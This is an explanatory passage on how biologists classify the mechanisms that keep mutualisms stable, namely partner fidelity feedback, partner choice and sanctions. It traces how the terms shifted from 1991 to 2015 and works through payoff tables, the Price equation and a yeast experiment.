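# Classifying what keeps mutualisms stable: partner fidelity feedback, partner choice and sanctions

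## What mutualism is and why cheating threatens it

A mutualism is an interaction between two species that increases the fitness of both, where fitness is the number of descendants an organism can expect to leave. For example, a bee drinks a flower's nectar and carries the pollen that the plant needs to set seed to the next flower. Providing a service usually lowers the provider's fitness, since a plant that makes nectar has less sugar left for its seeds, so the interaction is a mutualism only if each species gains more fitness than it loses.

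Because of that cost, a partner could gain by taking the benefit and giving less in return if nothing stopped it. Such a partner is called a cheater. Biologists sort the mechanisms that stop cheaters into three types. In partner fidelity feedback, a cheater loses because it stays tied to the partner it has weakened. In partner choice, individuals direct their cooperation to the more cooperative partners. In sanctions, a host reduces what a poor partner gains once the exchange is under way.

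Many mutualisms are also symbioses, long-term associations between two organisms. The larger partner, the host, houses or feeds the smaller one, the symbiont, which lives on or in it. These terms don't specify who benefits. *Can a Symbiont (Also) Be Food?* places symbioses on a spectrum from mutualism to parasitism, and sometimes the host benefits at the symbiont's expense. The single-celled *Paramecium bursaria* keeps algae inside its body and uses the products of their photosynthesis, but the algae have lower fitness than they would living free.

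Before assigning a case to one of the three mechanisms, researchers should check that both partners benefit. Many studies have measured what microbes do for their hosts, but according to *Experimental Evolution as an Underutilized Tool for Studying Beneficial Animal–Microbe Interactions*, few have demonstrated that the microbes benefit from their hosts. Whether a partner is beneficial can also depend on circumstances. For example, a microbe that protects its host from an enemy may be a net burden where the enemy is absent.

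### Six systems

A few cases recur in the literature on the three labels. Legumes, the plant family of peas, beans and clover, house bacteria called rhizobia in nodules, which are small swellings on their roots. The plant supplies carbon and other nutrients, and the bacteria convert ("fix") nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could have put into their own reproduction.

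A female yucca moth gathers pollen, lays her eggs inside a yucca flower and pollinates it. Her larvae hatch among the developing seeds and eat some of them. A moth that lays too many eggs, or lays eggs without pollinating, leaves the plant with fewer seeds. Yuccas abort many of the flowers that contain mostly the offspring of such moths.

Figs and fig wasps make a similar exchange inside the fig, an enclosed, hollow cluster of tiny flowers. A female wasp enters, pollinates some flowers and lays eggs in others, and each larva uses up one potential seed. In wasp species whose females collect pollen deliberately, a female that arrives without any can still lay her eggs.

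Cleaner fish live on reefs and eat parasites off the skin of larger fish, their clients. A cleaner can also bite off the client's own tissue, which is nutritious, but clients tend to avoid cleaners that do this, as *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating* notes.

Certain acacia trees grow hollow thorns where ants nest, and feed the ants nectar and small food bodies that grow on the leaves. The ants attack insects and mammals that eat the tree. Cheating ants nest in the thorns and take the food but do little or nothing to guard the tree.

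Mitochondria, the compartments that supply most of the energy in animal and plant cells, descend from free-living bacteria. A mitochondrion that does less for its cell can put more resources into copying itself. In *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms*, Shou (2015) describes how such mitochondria displace the cooperative ones in the same cell.

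### Transmission, modules and co-infection

These systems differ in how hosts acquire their partners. Mitochondria pass from parent to offspring (in most animals through the egg), which is called vertical transmission. A vertically transmitted symbiont's descendants live in its host's descendants, so a symbiont that stops its host from reproducing also ends its own line. In horizontal transmission, each new host acquires its symbionts from its surroundings. A legume seedling, for example, gets its rhizobia from the soil, and the descendants of the bacteria in its nodules will mostly live in other plants or in none.

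Horizontal transmission weakens the link between the partners' success, but the symbiont still benefits from having a host. *An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes* cites an estimate that more than 99% of the rhizobia in a soybean field are inside nodules. When the nodules age and break down, they release their bacteria, which can raise the soil population up to 200-fold. One strain that held only 7% of the nodules was ten times as abundant in soil where the soybeans had aged and died back as in soil where they had been removed before then, and a fivefold difference lasted five years. These figures are good evidence that rhizobia gain from the association. They do not show whether a strain that fixes nitrogen gains more than a strain in the same field that fixes none, and the stability of the mutualism depends on that comparison.

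Nodules, figs and individual yucca flowers are modules, parts of a host that the host can feed or cut off separately. *Compartmentalization drives the evolution of symbiotic cooperation* lists several things that a host with modules can do and a host with one undivided interior cannot: isolate symbionts and control their reproduction, reward cooperative ones and punish the rest, and keep rival strains from fighting each other.

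Modules help in this way only to the extent that the symbionts within each one are uniform. Co-infection means that several symbiont lineages share one host or one module, and the difference matters. A bean plant with fifty nodules and a different strain in each is co-infected as a plant, but each nodule holds a single strain, which the plant could in principle treat according to how well it cooperates. If two strains share one nodule, treating the nodule well or badly affects both strains alike. *Hosts winnow symbionts with multiple layers of absolute and conditional discrimination mechanisms* describes modules with more than one symbiont as common in nature.

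### The payoff puzzle

Suppose ten symbionts live in one host, and providing a service lowers a symbiont's fitness by 1 unit. Each symbiont that provides the service helps the host grow, which lets the host give each of the ten an extra half unit of food, whether or not it provides the service. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them.

| Symbionts that provide the service | Food for each symbiont | Net payoff to a provider | Net payoff to a withholder |
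|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4 | – |
| 9 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

When the two types live together, a withholder gets exactly 1 more than a provider because it saves the cost of providing. A symbiont also does better than it did before if it stops providing while the other nine continue. It goes from 4 to 4.5, because it loses half a unit of food but saves a whole unit of cost. Withholders therefore leave more descendants, and providers become rarer each generation until the population reaches the last row of the table, where every symbiont gets 0 instead of the 4 each would get if all provided.

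This is the reasoning behind the standard prediction that a mutualism without some stabilizing mechanism should collapse. Between species the problem is in one respect worse than within a species. Kin selection, the spread of a gene because it makes its bearers help relatives who carry the same gene, explains a great deal of cooperation among animals of one kind, but a bean plant and a bacterium are not relatives. As *Strategy Diversity Stabilizes Mutualism through Investment Cycles, Phase Polymorphism, and Spatial Bubbles* points out, two separate genomes control the interaction, and the spread of a successful strategy in one species does not bring about a matching strategy in the other. (Relatedness among the symbionts inside a host still matters a lot, as will appear in a moment.)

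Yet mutualisms mostly do not collapse. *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms* reports that even horizontally transmitted ones are stable, and that mutualists and cheaters can coexist over long evolutionary periods. The table must therefore be wrong in some way for real cases, and there are two obvious candidates for the error.

One assumption is that the host feeds everyone alike. If the host gave each withholder at least 1.5 units less food than it gave each provider, the providers would be ahead by at least half a unit in every row. Partner choice and sanctions both work by producing such a difference. The other assumption is that different lineages share the host. If a single lineage filled all ten places, only the top and bottom rows would remain. A lineage that provides would then get 4 and a lineage that withholds would get 0, even though the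 host doesn't discriminate. Partner fidelity feedback works in this situation.

The lineages need not be perfectly separate for this to help, as long as they are unevenly mixed. Shou gives an example that leaves out the second species for simplicity. Each cooperator leaves one offspring and enables every other member of its group to have one more, while each cheater leaves two offspring and helps nobody. Take two groups of six, one with a single cooperator and one with five. The first group grows to 16 members, of whom 1 is a cooperator, and the second grows to 32, of whom 25 are. The cooperators' share falls within both groups, from 17% to 6% and from 83% to 78%, but the more cooperative group grows so much more that their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 54%. If the same 12 individuals are instead split so that each group starts with three cooperators, the same rules give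 cooperators only 18 of the 48 offspring, or 37.5%.

In some mutualisms there may be no puzzle to solve. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* simulates trade between plants and mycorrhizal fungi, which live on plant roots and exchange soil nutrients for carbon. For some combinations of strategies, a change in the exchange that hurt the plant also hurt the fungus, and a change that helped one let it grow and trade more with the other. Giving less was then a worse strategy, and feedback alone kept the mutualism stable. But feedback in this model runs between one plant and one fungus, so no neighbouring fungus can live off another's contribution, and the bleak result in the table above depends on such neighbours. The model shows that mutual benefit can be enough when partners are paired off, but it does little to explain stability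 in a legume with many strains on its roots.

### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theory had a well-known account of how cooperation could survive cheating before biologists had the three labels. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so in a single encounter both defect and get 1. In the repeated game, the same two players meet again after each round with probability *w*. Tit-for-tat is the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, a permanent defector gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, while a steady cooperator gets 3 every time.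 The cooperator's expected total, 3/(1 − *w*), exceeds the defector's, 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), once *w* is above one half. Tit-for-tat holds out against a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating only if *w* is at least two thirds. Cooperation can therefore last if the players are likely enough to meet again and each responds to what the other did.

The classification of mutualisms began as a reaction to this model, which fits some of them badly. The two players in the game cannot leave each other, whereas a client fish can swim to another cleaner. The game also holds the payoffs constant from round to round, so a defector still gains the full 5 from a cooperator that has already been exploited ten times. But a symbiont that drains a real host makes it sicker, and will find less to take next time even if the host goes on cooperating unconditionally. The cheater then loses without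 any response like tit-for-tat's. In other mutualisms there is hardly a second round in which to respond. A female fig wasp, for example, typically dies inside the fig she has entered.

### Why the label matters

Biologists have disagreed about how to classify the mechanisms that keep some mutualisms stable. Shou lists figs and fig wasps, yuccas and yucca moths, and legumes and rhizobia as cases that some authors attribute to partner choice and others to partner fidelity feedback.

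Each mechanism fails under different conditions, so knowing which one is at work helps predict what would make the mutualism break down. Suppose a legume crop grows in a field where some of the rhizobia fix little nitrogen. If only feedback between whole plants and their bacteria keeps these poor strains rare, they should start to spread once several strains colonize the same plant, because they can benefit from the nitrogen that their neighbours supply. If the plant instead chooses among strains before letting them in, mixed soil is harmless, but a poor strain could spread if it resembles a good one at the root surface. If the plant sanctions whole nodules, neither is a serious threat, but a poor strain that shares a nodule with a good one may escape. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, call this piggybacking and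 set out to test for it.

A plant breeder who thought partner fidelity feedback kept a legume crop's mutualism with its nodule bacteria stable would track how many strains each plant carries, but would have no reason to look inside the nodules. If the breeder also selected for high yield in well-fertilized plots, where feeding useless bacteria does a plant little harm, the crop might lose its ability to sanction them without the breeder noticing.

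## How the three labels were defined and how their meanings shifted

Biologists coined the three labels separately, over a little more than a decade, each time to describe mutualisms that the existing terms fitted badly. The meanings therefore overlap, and two researchers can agree on everything a yucca or a bean plant does and still label it differently. Some of the disagreement over figs, yuccas and legumes comes from this overlap rather than from the evidence.

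### Partner fidelity and partner choice in 1991

James Bull and William Rice introduced two of the terms in *Distinguishing Mechanisms for the Evolution of Co-operation* (1991). In what they called partner fidelity, an individual interacts with the same partner, or the same few partners, an indefinite number of times, and those partners can penalise it later if it fails to cooperate. Their typical model was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They noted that recent work on cooperation between species had emphasised this kind of model, and they accepted that many of the reported examples seemed to fit it.

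Bull and Rice proposed partner choice for the few examples that didn't fit partner fidelity. Under partner choice, two individuals interact only once, so a cheated partner can't retaliate in a later round. Cooperation can still last if the relationship is lopsided, so that one partner can reward cooperators more than cheaters "in advance of any possible exploitation". Bull and Rice offered yuccas with their moths and figs with their wasps as possible cases. In both, the insect delivers its service (or fails to) on arrival, and the plant loses seeds to the larvae later, so the plant's loss can depend on what the insect did.

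Whether a yucca acts "in advance" depends on what counts as exploitation, because the moth has already laid her eggs in a flower by the time the plant drops it. The eggs themselves do the plant little harm. The real loss comes when the larvae hatch and eat seeds, and the yucca avoids it by dropping the flower early. If exploitation means eating seeds, the yucca acts in advance, as the 1991 sense of choice requires. If exploitation begins when a moth lays eggs without pollinating, the yucca acts afterwards, and dropping the flower looks like a penalty. Later writers have not always taken exploitation to mean seed eating in this case.

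A second difficulty is that the 1991 terms differ both in how many times the partners interact and in when the response comes. Partner fidelity combines many interactions with a response that comes after a partner cheats. Partner choice combines one interaction with a response that comes before the partner is rewarded. These features need not go together. A client fish may return repeatedly to a good cleaner and avoid a bad one, which combines repeated interaction with a choice of partner. A rhizobium enters a plant once, and the two then exchange nitrogen and carbon for weeks, during which the plant can cut supplies. Which term applies depends on whether that counts as one interaction or a long series, which is hard to say.

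### Sanctions and the legume problem

The third label, sanctions, came from work on legumes. As in the payoff table above, several strains of rhizobia infect the same plant, and a strain that saves resources by not fixing nitrogen can outcompete the others. Partner choice in the 1991 sense would solve this if the plant could turn such strains away. But according to Denison (2000), in *Legume Sanctions and the Evolution of Symbiotic Cooperation by Rhizobia*, legumes cannot consistently recognise parasitic rhizobia, which then enter the plant's cells and use its resources for their own reproduction. Any effective response therefore has to come after exploitation has started. Denison proposed that "postinfection legume sanctions" may keep rhizobia from evolving into parasites.

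His argument, and what the word can mean, depend on some details of nodule biology. Inside a nodule, ordinary rhizobia change into a specialised nitrogen-fixing form called bacteroids. Soybeans and common beans have determinate nodules, which stop growing early, and the bacteroids in them typically keep the ability to reproduce. If the plant attacked individual bacteroids that fixed little nitrogen, for example with enzymes that digest them, it would directly reduce the number of descendants they leave, so sanctions on single bacteroids would select for cooperation.

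Peas and clover have indeterminate nodules, which keep growing at the tip, and their bacteroids generally cannot reproduce. Destroying a bacteroid that cannot reproduce does not affect how rhizobia evolve. But an indeterminate nodule also contains rhizobia that have not turned into bacteroids, and these survive to replenish the soil population when the nodule dies. Denison suggested that the plant could affect them by sanctioning the whole nodule, for instance by letting less oxygen into it. If the nodule holds a single strain, these undifferentiated rhizobia are close relatives of the bacteroids. Kin selection then favors a strain whose bacteroids fix nitrogen, because doing so helps their relatives survive.

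A host's response that harms an uncooperative partner can work as a sanction, in the evolutionary sense, only if it lowers the reproduction of that partner or its relatives. Denison also saw that nodules holding more than one strain could weaken whole-nodule sanctions, and he wrote in 2000 that nobody knew how common these mixed nodules were in the field.

Two years later West, Kiers and colleagues, in *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, turned the idea into a general model and widened it to include both rewards for more beneficial partners and punishment for less beneficial ones. More importantly, they showed how sanctions can benefit the individual that carries them out, so that natural selection can favour plants that supply more resources to better nodules. As an invented example, suppose one nodule returns three units of nitrogen for each unit of carbon and another returns one. A plant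 that moves a unit of carbon from the poor nodule to the good one gains two units of nitrogen, provided the good nodule can use the extra carbon. The plant benefits immediately, even if no rhizobium ever behaves better as a result.

Governments that impose sanctions, in the everyday sense of the word, usually accept a loss of trade in the hope of changing someone's conduct, but West and colleagues' plants need not accept any such loss. A reader who brings the everyday meaning to the biology will expect costly punishment, which harms the cheater and, at the time, the punisher too, and will find little sign of it in a plant that simply feeds its best nodules. Both meanings are in use, and much of the later argument about whether plants "really" sanction depends on which one a writer has in mind.

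Experimental evidence for sanctions soon followed. In *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues describe host sanctions as monitoring a symbiont's performance and penalising "cheats". They stopped a normally cooperative strain from fixing nitrogen by replacing the air with a mixture of argon and oxygen, and soybeans penalised it. Because the strain normally cooperated, the plants must have reacted, directly or indirectly, to the lack of nitrogen rather than to some mark of bad strains. This response to performance separates a sanction from partner choice in the 1991 sense more clearly than timing does. A plant that turns a strain away at the root must rely on some sign of how the strain will perform, which a cheating strain could copy, whereas a plant that cuts off a nodule can respond to the nitrogen itself.

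### The 2004 scheme

By the early 2000s biologists had partner fidelity, partner choice, sanctions, kin selection, reciprocity and several other terms, with no agreed account of how they fitted together. Sachs, Mueller and colleagues (2004) set out to supply one in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Bull was one of the four authors, so the paper is partly a revision of his own earlier terms. It covers cooperation within species as well as between them, which most schemes do not, and it distinguishes three general ways in which cooperation can evolve and persist:

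- Directed reciprocation is cooperation with individuals that give something in return.
- Shared genes covers cooperation with relatives, as in kin selection.
- Byproduct benefits arise when an individual does what serves it anyway and another happens to gain.

A beetle that lives on elephant dung gets a byproduct benefit. The elephant would gain nothing by withholding its dung, so there is no cheating to prevent and none of the three labels applies. Byproduct benefits are therefore worth checking for first. Shared genes matter mostly within a species, but they can also matter in a mutualism, as in Denison's indeterminate nodules, where the bacteroids benefit from their work through their relatives. One system can fit two of the categories at once.

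Sachs and colleagues made their most consequential change within directed reciprocation, the category containing the terms that concern mutualism. Bull and Rice had treated the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as the model of partner fidelity. The 2004 paper split it into two components. It used "partner fidelity feedback" for the players staying together, so that each one's future depends on how the other fares, and "partner choice" for each player's response to what the other did.

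A calculation shows why the split is reasonable. If one player in the earlier repeated game cooperates unconditionally instead of playing tit-for-tat, and the payoffs stay the same, a permanent defector gets 5 in every round. The defector's expected total is 5/(1 − *w*), where *w* is again the chance of another round, while a player who cooperates expects 3/(1 − *w*). Repeated pairing does not deter a cheater here, however long it lasts, because neither player responds and the payoffs never change.

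If exploitation weakens the victim, the defector's gain shrinks each round by a factor *d*, from 5 to 5*d* to 5*d*² and so on. Its expected total is then 5/(1 − *wd*), and cooperating does better when *w* is greater than 2/(5 − 3*d*). If the victim loses half its value each round, *w* must exceed 4/7, or about 0.57. If one round of exploitation ruins the victim, *w* need only exceed 0.4. If exploitation leaves it unharmed, *d* is 1 and no value of *w* is high enough. When *w* is above the threshold, defecting does worse even though the victim keeps cooperating and does not notice or remember being exploited.

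This is partner fidelity feedback in the 2004 sense, because the return is automatic and requires no recognition. The numbers above are invented and the assumption of steady decline is crude, but the example shows that feedback needs both a lasting association and a partner that deteriorates when exploited. Tit-for-tat, by contrast, works in the standard game with constant payoffs, where all the deterrence comes from the partner's response.

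Sachs and colleagues put that response under partner choice, which they defined much more broadly than Bull and Rice had, as any differential response to cooperative and uncooperative partners. An individual can choose by refusing a partner at the start, ending an exchange already under way, or doing something that lowers a selfish partner's fitness. On this definition, a client that swims off to another cleaner is exercising partner choice, and so is a soybean that cuts supplies to a nodule, even though the bacteria had already been inside its cells for some time.

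The 2004 definitions also apply to each partner's cooperation separately, although people usually say that one mechanism maintains a mutualism as a whole. Fig trees can abort a fig that a wasp has not pollinated, or fewer of her offspring may develop in it, which helps explain why wasps bring pollen. It does not explain why the tree lets larvae eat any of its potential seeds. In species where the wasps pollinate deliberately, females collect pollen from the fig in which they grew up, so a tree that raised no wasps would send out no pollen. The tree would lose automatically, without any wasp discriminating against it. Under the 2004 definitions, the wasp's cooperation therefore falls under partner choice and the tree's under partner fidelity feedback, so calling figs a case of partner choice describes only the wasp's cooperation.

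The rule removes some false disagreements, where one researcher has explained the host's behaviour and another the symbiont's. It can't settle the main disputes, over the labels for legumes, yuccas and figs, because the researchers involved are mostly trying to explain the behaviour of the same partner, the bacteria or the insects.

### What moved, and where the cases ended up

Between 1991 and 2004, the penalty that a partner imposes on a cheater after the fact was reclassified from partner fidelity to partner choice. Under Bull and Rice's 1991 definition, a penalty by the same partner in a later interaction was the mark of fidelity. Under the 2004 definition, it is a differential response and so a form of choice. Fidelity, renamed "partner fidelity feedback", was limited to automatic effects, and a response no longer had to come before exploitation to count as choice. Citing both papers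 for a single definition of either term therefore conflates two different definitions.

The 2004 scheme had no separate category for sanctions. Shou describes it as sorting many named mechanisms, including host sanctions and reciprocity, into partner choice or partner fidelity feedback. There is a good case for merging sanctions with choice, since refusing a bad strain and starving it later both steer resources towards better partners. But "choice" then covers two responses that fail under different conditions.

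Shou reports that Archetti and colleagues then extended partner choice again to include "screening", in which an individual responds to every partner in the same way, but the response happens to favour cooperators. For example, a host would be screening if it set the same entry conditions for every symbiont and only cooperators could meet them. Because such a host ends up with better partners without recognising them, the absence of recognition is no longer enough to show that a case is partner fidelity feedback.

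Other researchers classified the same cases differently. Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2010), in *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism*, took sanctions to mean costly punishment and argued that the published data on legumes and yuccas fitted feedback better. Two years later, Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012), in *Precision of host sanctions in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, listed yuccas, figs, legumes and some plants with mycorrhizal fungi as documented cases of host sanctions. The yucca study they cite dates from 1994, three years after Bull and Rice used yuccas to illustrate choice. In Jandér and colleagues' account, however, plants seem to allocate resources to the tissues and symbionts that benefit them most, and the lower fitness of cheaters is a by-product. They did not claim that punishing cheaters is costly to hosts.

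The table shows how each paper classifies five cases. The entries concern the cooperation of the symbiont or pollinator, except for tit-for-tat, where they concern what deters a defector. An asterisk marks a classification inferred from the paper's definitions, and a dash marks a case the paper doesn't clearly classify.

| Case | Bull and Rice (1991) | Sachs and colleagues (2004) | Weyl and colleagues (2010) | Jandér and colleagues (2012) | Shou (2015) |
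|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | fidelity | choice | – | – | choice* |
| Yuccas and moths | choice | choice* | feedback | sanction | depends on level* |
| Figs and wasps | choice | choice* | – | sanction | depends on level* |
| Legumes and rhizobia | fidelity* | choice | feedback | sanction | depends on level |
| Mitochondria | fidelity* | feedback* | – | – | feedback and choice, at different levels |

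The labels vary most in the legume row. The inferred entry for 1991 is also the least certain, because it depends on counting the weeks of exchange in a nodule as a series of interactions, with the plant able to penalise the bacteria in later ones. If the whole association counts as a single interaction, the legume fits neither 1991 term, since the plant responds too late for choice. This is presumably part of why Denison needed another word.

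Some of the differences between columns are verbal. Sachs and colleagues and Jandér and colleagues could agree about what a soybean does to a poor nodule and still call it "choice" and "sanction" respectively. The difference between Weyl and colleagues and Jandér and colleagues is partly verbal, because the two papers define "sanction" differently, and partly factual, because a plant that actively cuts off one nodule is doing something different from a plant whose unproductive tissues simply wither. An experiment could help with the factual part, but it can't settle what "sanction" ought to mean.

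The 2004 scheme did not replace its predecessors. *Stabilizing mechanisms in a legume-rhizobium mutualism* treats partner choice and sanctioning as two mechanisms that may both help to keep out less beneficial strains. Its general term for what they have in common is "preferential rewarding", where Sachs and colleagues use "choice".

Research on people still uses something close to the 1991 vocabulary. *Selectivity in early prosocial behavior* describes "partner control" or "partner fidelity" models of reciprocity, in which two individuals cannot withdraw or switch partners and can respond to bad behaviour only by punishing it. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* calls tit-for-tat a "sanction-based" strategy. The same tit-for-tat rule has therefore been classed as fidelity, choice and sanctions.

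Psychologists who contrast partner control with partner choice are asking whether an individual can leave. Biologists who contrast choice with sanctions are usually asking when the individual responds, and those who contrast choice with feedback are asking whether it discriminates between partners at all. A plant that starves a nodule cannot leave, because the bacteria are inside its roots, but it does discriminate, and it responds late. Its response can therefore be called control by the psychologists' definition, sanctions by Denison's and choice by Sachs and colleagues', without contradiction.

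### Four questions for assigning a case

The three labels stay distinct if partner fidelity feedback is defined as in Sachs and colleagues, sanctions as in Denison, and partner choice narrowly, as discrimination before the exchange. Tit-for-tat then counts, somewhat oddly, as a sanction within a lasting pair, though that is roughly what the strategy is. With these definitions, a researcher can classify a case by asking four questions. Each question concerns one partner's cooperation, so a full account of a mutualism requires asking all four once for each partner.

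1. Would a cheater lose even if its partner treated everyone alike? If so, feedback is at work. The answer depends on how much of the damage returns to the cheater and how much falls on others, which is why co-infection matters so much here. A yes does not rule out the other mechanisms, since a host can discriminate against a symbiont that would have lost anyway.

2. Does the partner discriminate before the exchange? A legume that admits one strain of rhizobia more readily than another is exercising partner choice in the narrow sense. For yuccas and figs the researcher first has to say when the exchange begins, at the insect's arrival or when the larvae start to feed, and should say so openly, because the label can depend on it.

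3. Does the partner withdraw support afterwards, and does withdrawing pay at once? Withdrawal in response to poor service is a sanction. If it pays at once, as in the example of carbon moved to a better nodule, natural selection can favour it whether or not it ever changes any symbiont's behaviour. If it costs the host something at the time, it is costly punishment, and the researcher has to find the later gain that makes up for the cost.

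4. At which level does the researcher count the partners? A plant, a root nodule and a single cell can each be a partner, and the answers to the other three questions can change with the level.

The published reviews of Shou's paper illustrate the last point. One referee, presumably James Bull (the journal named him and Luke McNally as the two referees), recalled a hypothetical case that he and Joel Sachs had puzzled over years before. In it, nitrogen-fixing bacteria colonise separate patches of a plant's root. Where they supply enough nitrogen, the plant cells in the patch multiply and automatically feed them, and the patch grows into a working nodule. Where they supply none, the plant cells die and the bacteria die with them, so within a patch the mechanism is feedback. But the plant as a whole ends up rewarding cooperative bacteria more than the others, and at that level, the referee wrote,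 the mechanism "is (I hope) partner choice".

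## Testing for partner fidelity feedback

In partner fidelity feedback, a symbiont improves its host's condition, and the two stay together long enough for the healthier host to produce more food, living space or offspring. Part of that extra reaches the symbiont that helped. A cheater weakens its host and so gets less back. This can happen even if the host treats all its symbionts alike.

Mitochondria are the textbook case. The advantage that a cheating mitochondrion has in copying itself can come from competition for proteins, because reading the genes that the cell needs takes the same proteins as copying the mitochondrial genome. What counts against the cheater is its dependence on the animal's eggs to reach the next generation. Shou points out that a mother puts only a small number of mitochondrial genomes into each egg. If she carries a mixture of working and defective ones, chance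 gives some eggs mostly working genomes and others mostly defective ones, and the offspring with many defective genomes do worse. (Selection also acts on mitochondria within cells, at several levels.)

Ants and acacias are the other standard example. An ant colony can occupy the same tree for years. If it keeps plant-eating insects and mammals away, the tree keeps more of its leaves and can grow more hollow thorns and food bodies, giving the colony more room and food. A colony that does not guard ends up in a smaller, barer tree. This counts as partner fidelity feedback if the tree's poor condition fully explains the poor supply. Biologists have also described some ant-plants as sanctioning bad guards, which would mean that the plant withholds more than its condition forces it to. A colony that can send out its young queens before the tree declines escapes much of the loss.

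### When helping pays

A simple inequality ties these steps together. It is only an illustration and comes from no published model. Suppose that helping costs a symbiont lineage *c* and raises the host's output by *b*. The host's symbionts together receive a share *s* of the extra output, the association continues long enough for this return to arrive with probability *w*, and *n* equally abundant lineages split it. Helping then pays if

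*w* · *s* · *b* / *n* > *c*.

Let *b* be 10, *s* 0.4, *w* 0.9 and *c* 1. The symbionts' share of the extra output is 4 units, and their expected return is 3.6 after allowing for the chance that the association ends first. A lineage that has the host to itself gets all 3.6 units, which is more than the cost of 1. Each lineage gets 1.8 if there are two and 1.2 if there are three, so helping still gives a net benefit. With four lineages, each gets 0.9, which is less than the cost of helping.

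A longer association would not solve this problem. Even if *w* were 1, four lineages would get back exactly 1 each and only break even. A lone lineage gains from helping whenever *w* is above 0.25. So a symbiont with a host to itself can gain from helping even when the association is rather unreliable, while one that shares its host with many others may gain nothing even if the association is certain to last.

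Lineages are rarely equally abundant, but the inequality can account for this if 1/*n* is replaced with the fraction of the host's symbionts that belong to the lineage. With the same numbers, a lineage gains from helping if it makes up more than about 28% of the symbionts. In the same host, a lineage that makes up half of the symbionts would therefore gain from helping, while one that makes up a tenth would gain from cheating.

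*Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes* uses relatedness, *R*, for the same purpose. In its equations, a fraction *R* of the feedback that a symbiont receives depends on its own cooperation, and the remaining 1 − *R* depends on the average cooperation of symbionts in general, which it can do little to change. If *n* equally abundant and unrelated lineages share a host, *R* is 1/*n*. The paper also notes that feedback can occur in fairly short associations. The partners only need to stay together until the return arrives.

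In *A general model for the evolution of mutualisms*, Kevin Foster and Tom Wenseleers (2006) identified three things that favour cooperation between species: a high ratio of benefit to cost, high relatedness within each species, and high fidelity between the species. These correspond roughly to *b*/*c*, 1/*n* and *w* in the inequality. Foster and Wenseleers also concluded that feedback and partner choice explain more of the cooperation between species than any genetic correlation between one species' cooperators and the other's.

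### How uneven the groups have to be

The inequality describes a typical host, but hosts differ by chance, so cooperators can spread overall even while their share falls within every host. This happens in Shou's example of two groups of six, where cooperators go from 6 of 12 to 26 of 48 overall.

The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, splits this change into two parts. Let *P* be a group's initial share of cooperators, Δ*P* the change in that share, and *π* the group's final size. Then

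(average *π*) × (change in the cooperators' overall share) = covariance of *π* and *P* + average of *π* · Δ*P*.

The covariance is positive if groups that start with more cooperators grow larger. The second term is negative if cheaters outgrow cooperators within groups.

In Shou's example the two groups grow to 16 and 32, an average of 24. The overall share of cooperators rises by 1/24 (from 24/48 to 26/48), so the left side is 24 × 1/24, or 1. On the right, the final sizes are 8 below and 8 above their average, and the initial shares of 1/6 and 5/6 are 1/3 below and 1/3 above their average, so the covariance is 8 × 1/3, or 2.67. Within the first group the share falls from 1/6 to 1/16, and multiplying this change by the group's final size of 16 gives −1.67. The second group also gives −1.67, because its share falls half as much but it has twice as many members. The average within-group term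 is therefore −1.67, and adding it to the covariance gives 1, which equals the left side.

The same rules give the results for other ways of dividing the six cooperators between the groups.

| Cooperators in the two groups at the start | Covariance term | Within-group term | Cooperators' share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 6 | 6 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.67 | −1.67 | 54% |
| 2 and 4 | 0.67 | −2.67 | 42% |
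| 3 and 3 | 0 | −3 | 37.5% |

Under these rules, cooperators win overall only if the groups are nearly pure. They still lose when one group starts with twice as many cooperators as the other.

Groups founded by very few individuals become nearly pure by chance. A group that descends from one individual contains only cooperators or only cheaters, as in the first row. Shou lists several causes of such bottlenecks, including the spread of a few individuals into new territory, dilution, and population crashes that cheaters cause. A small number of mitochondrial genomes per egg has the same effect.

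Groups can be uneven by chance or because hosts choose cooperative partners. The Price equation can show that uneven grouping favours cooperators, but it can't distinguish these causes because the calculation is the same for both. Separating them requires either an experiment or a system whose hosts cannot choose partners.

### Yeast that cannot choose

In *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating*, Babak Momeni and colleagues built such a system from three strains of baker's yeast that could not interbreed. The cooperator needed the nutrient lysine and released another nutrient, adenine. Its partner needed adenine and released lysine. The cheater needed lysine but released no adenine, and it grew about 2% faster than the cooperator when lysine was plentiful. None of the strains could recognise another, and any cell close enough could take up the lysine that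 the partner released.

The researchers scattered equal numbers of the three strains at random on a gel, at 3,000 cells per square millimetre, and let them grow for about six to eight generations. On gel containing adenine and lysine, no strain depended on another, and the cheater outgrew the cooperator, as expected from its 2% advantage. On gel without the two nutrients, the cooperator outgrew the cheater.

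Cross-sections of the colonies showed that cooperators and partners had grown into each other and formed tall mounds, while the cheaters sat around the edges and grew poorly. Partner cells next to a cooperator receive adenine and multiply, which puts more lysine beside the cooperator. Those next to a cheater get no adenine and do not spread, so the cheater soon runs short of lysine. Cooperators therefore ended up with more partner neighbours than cheaters did, although the initial positions were random.

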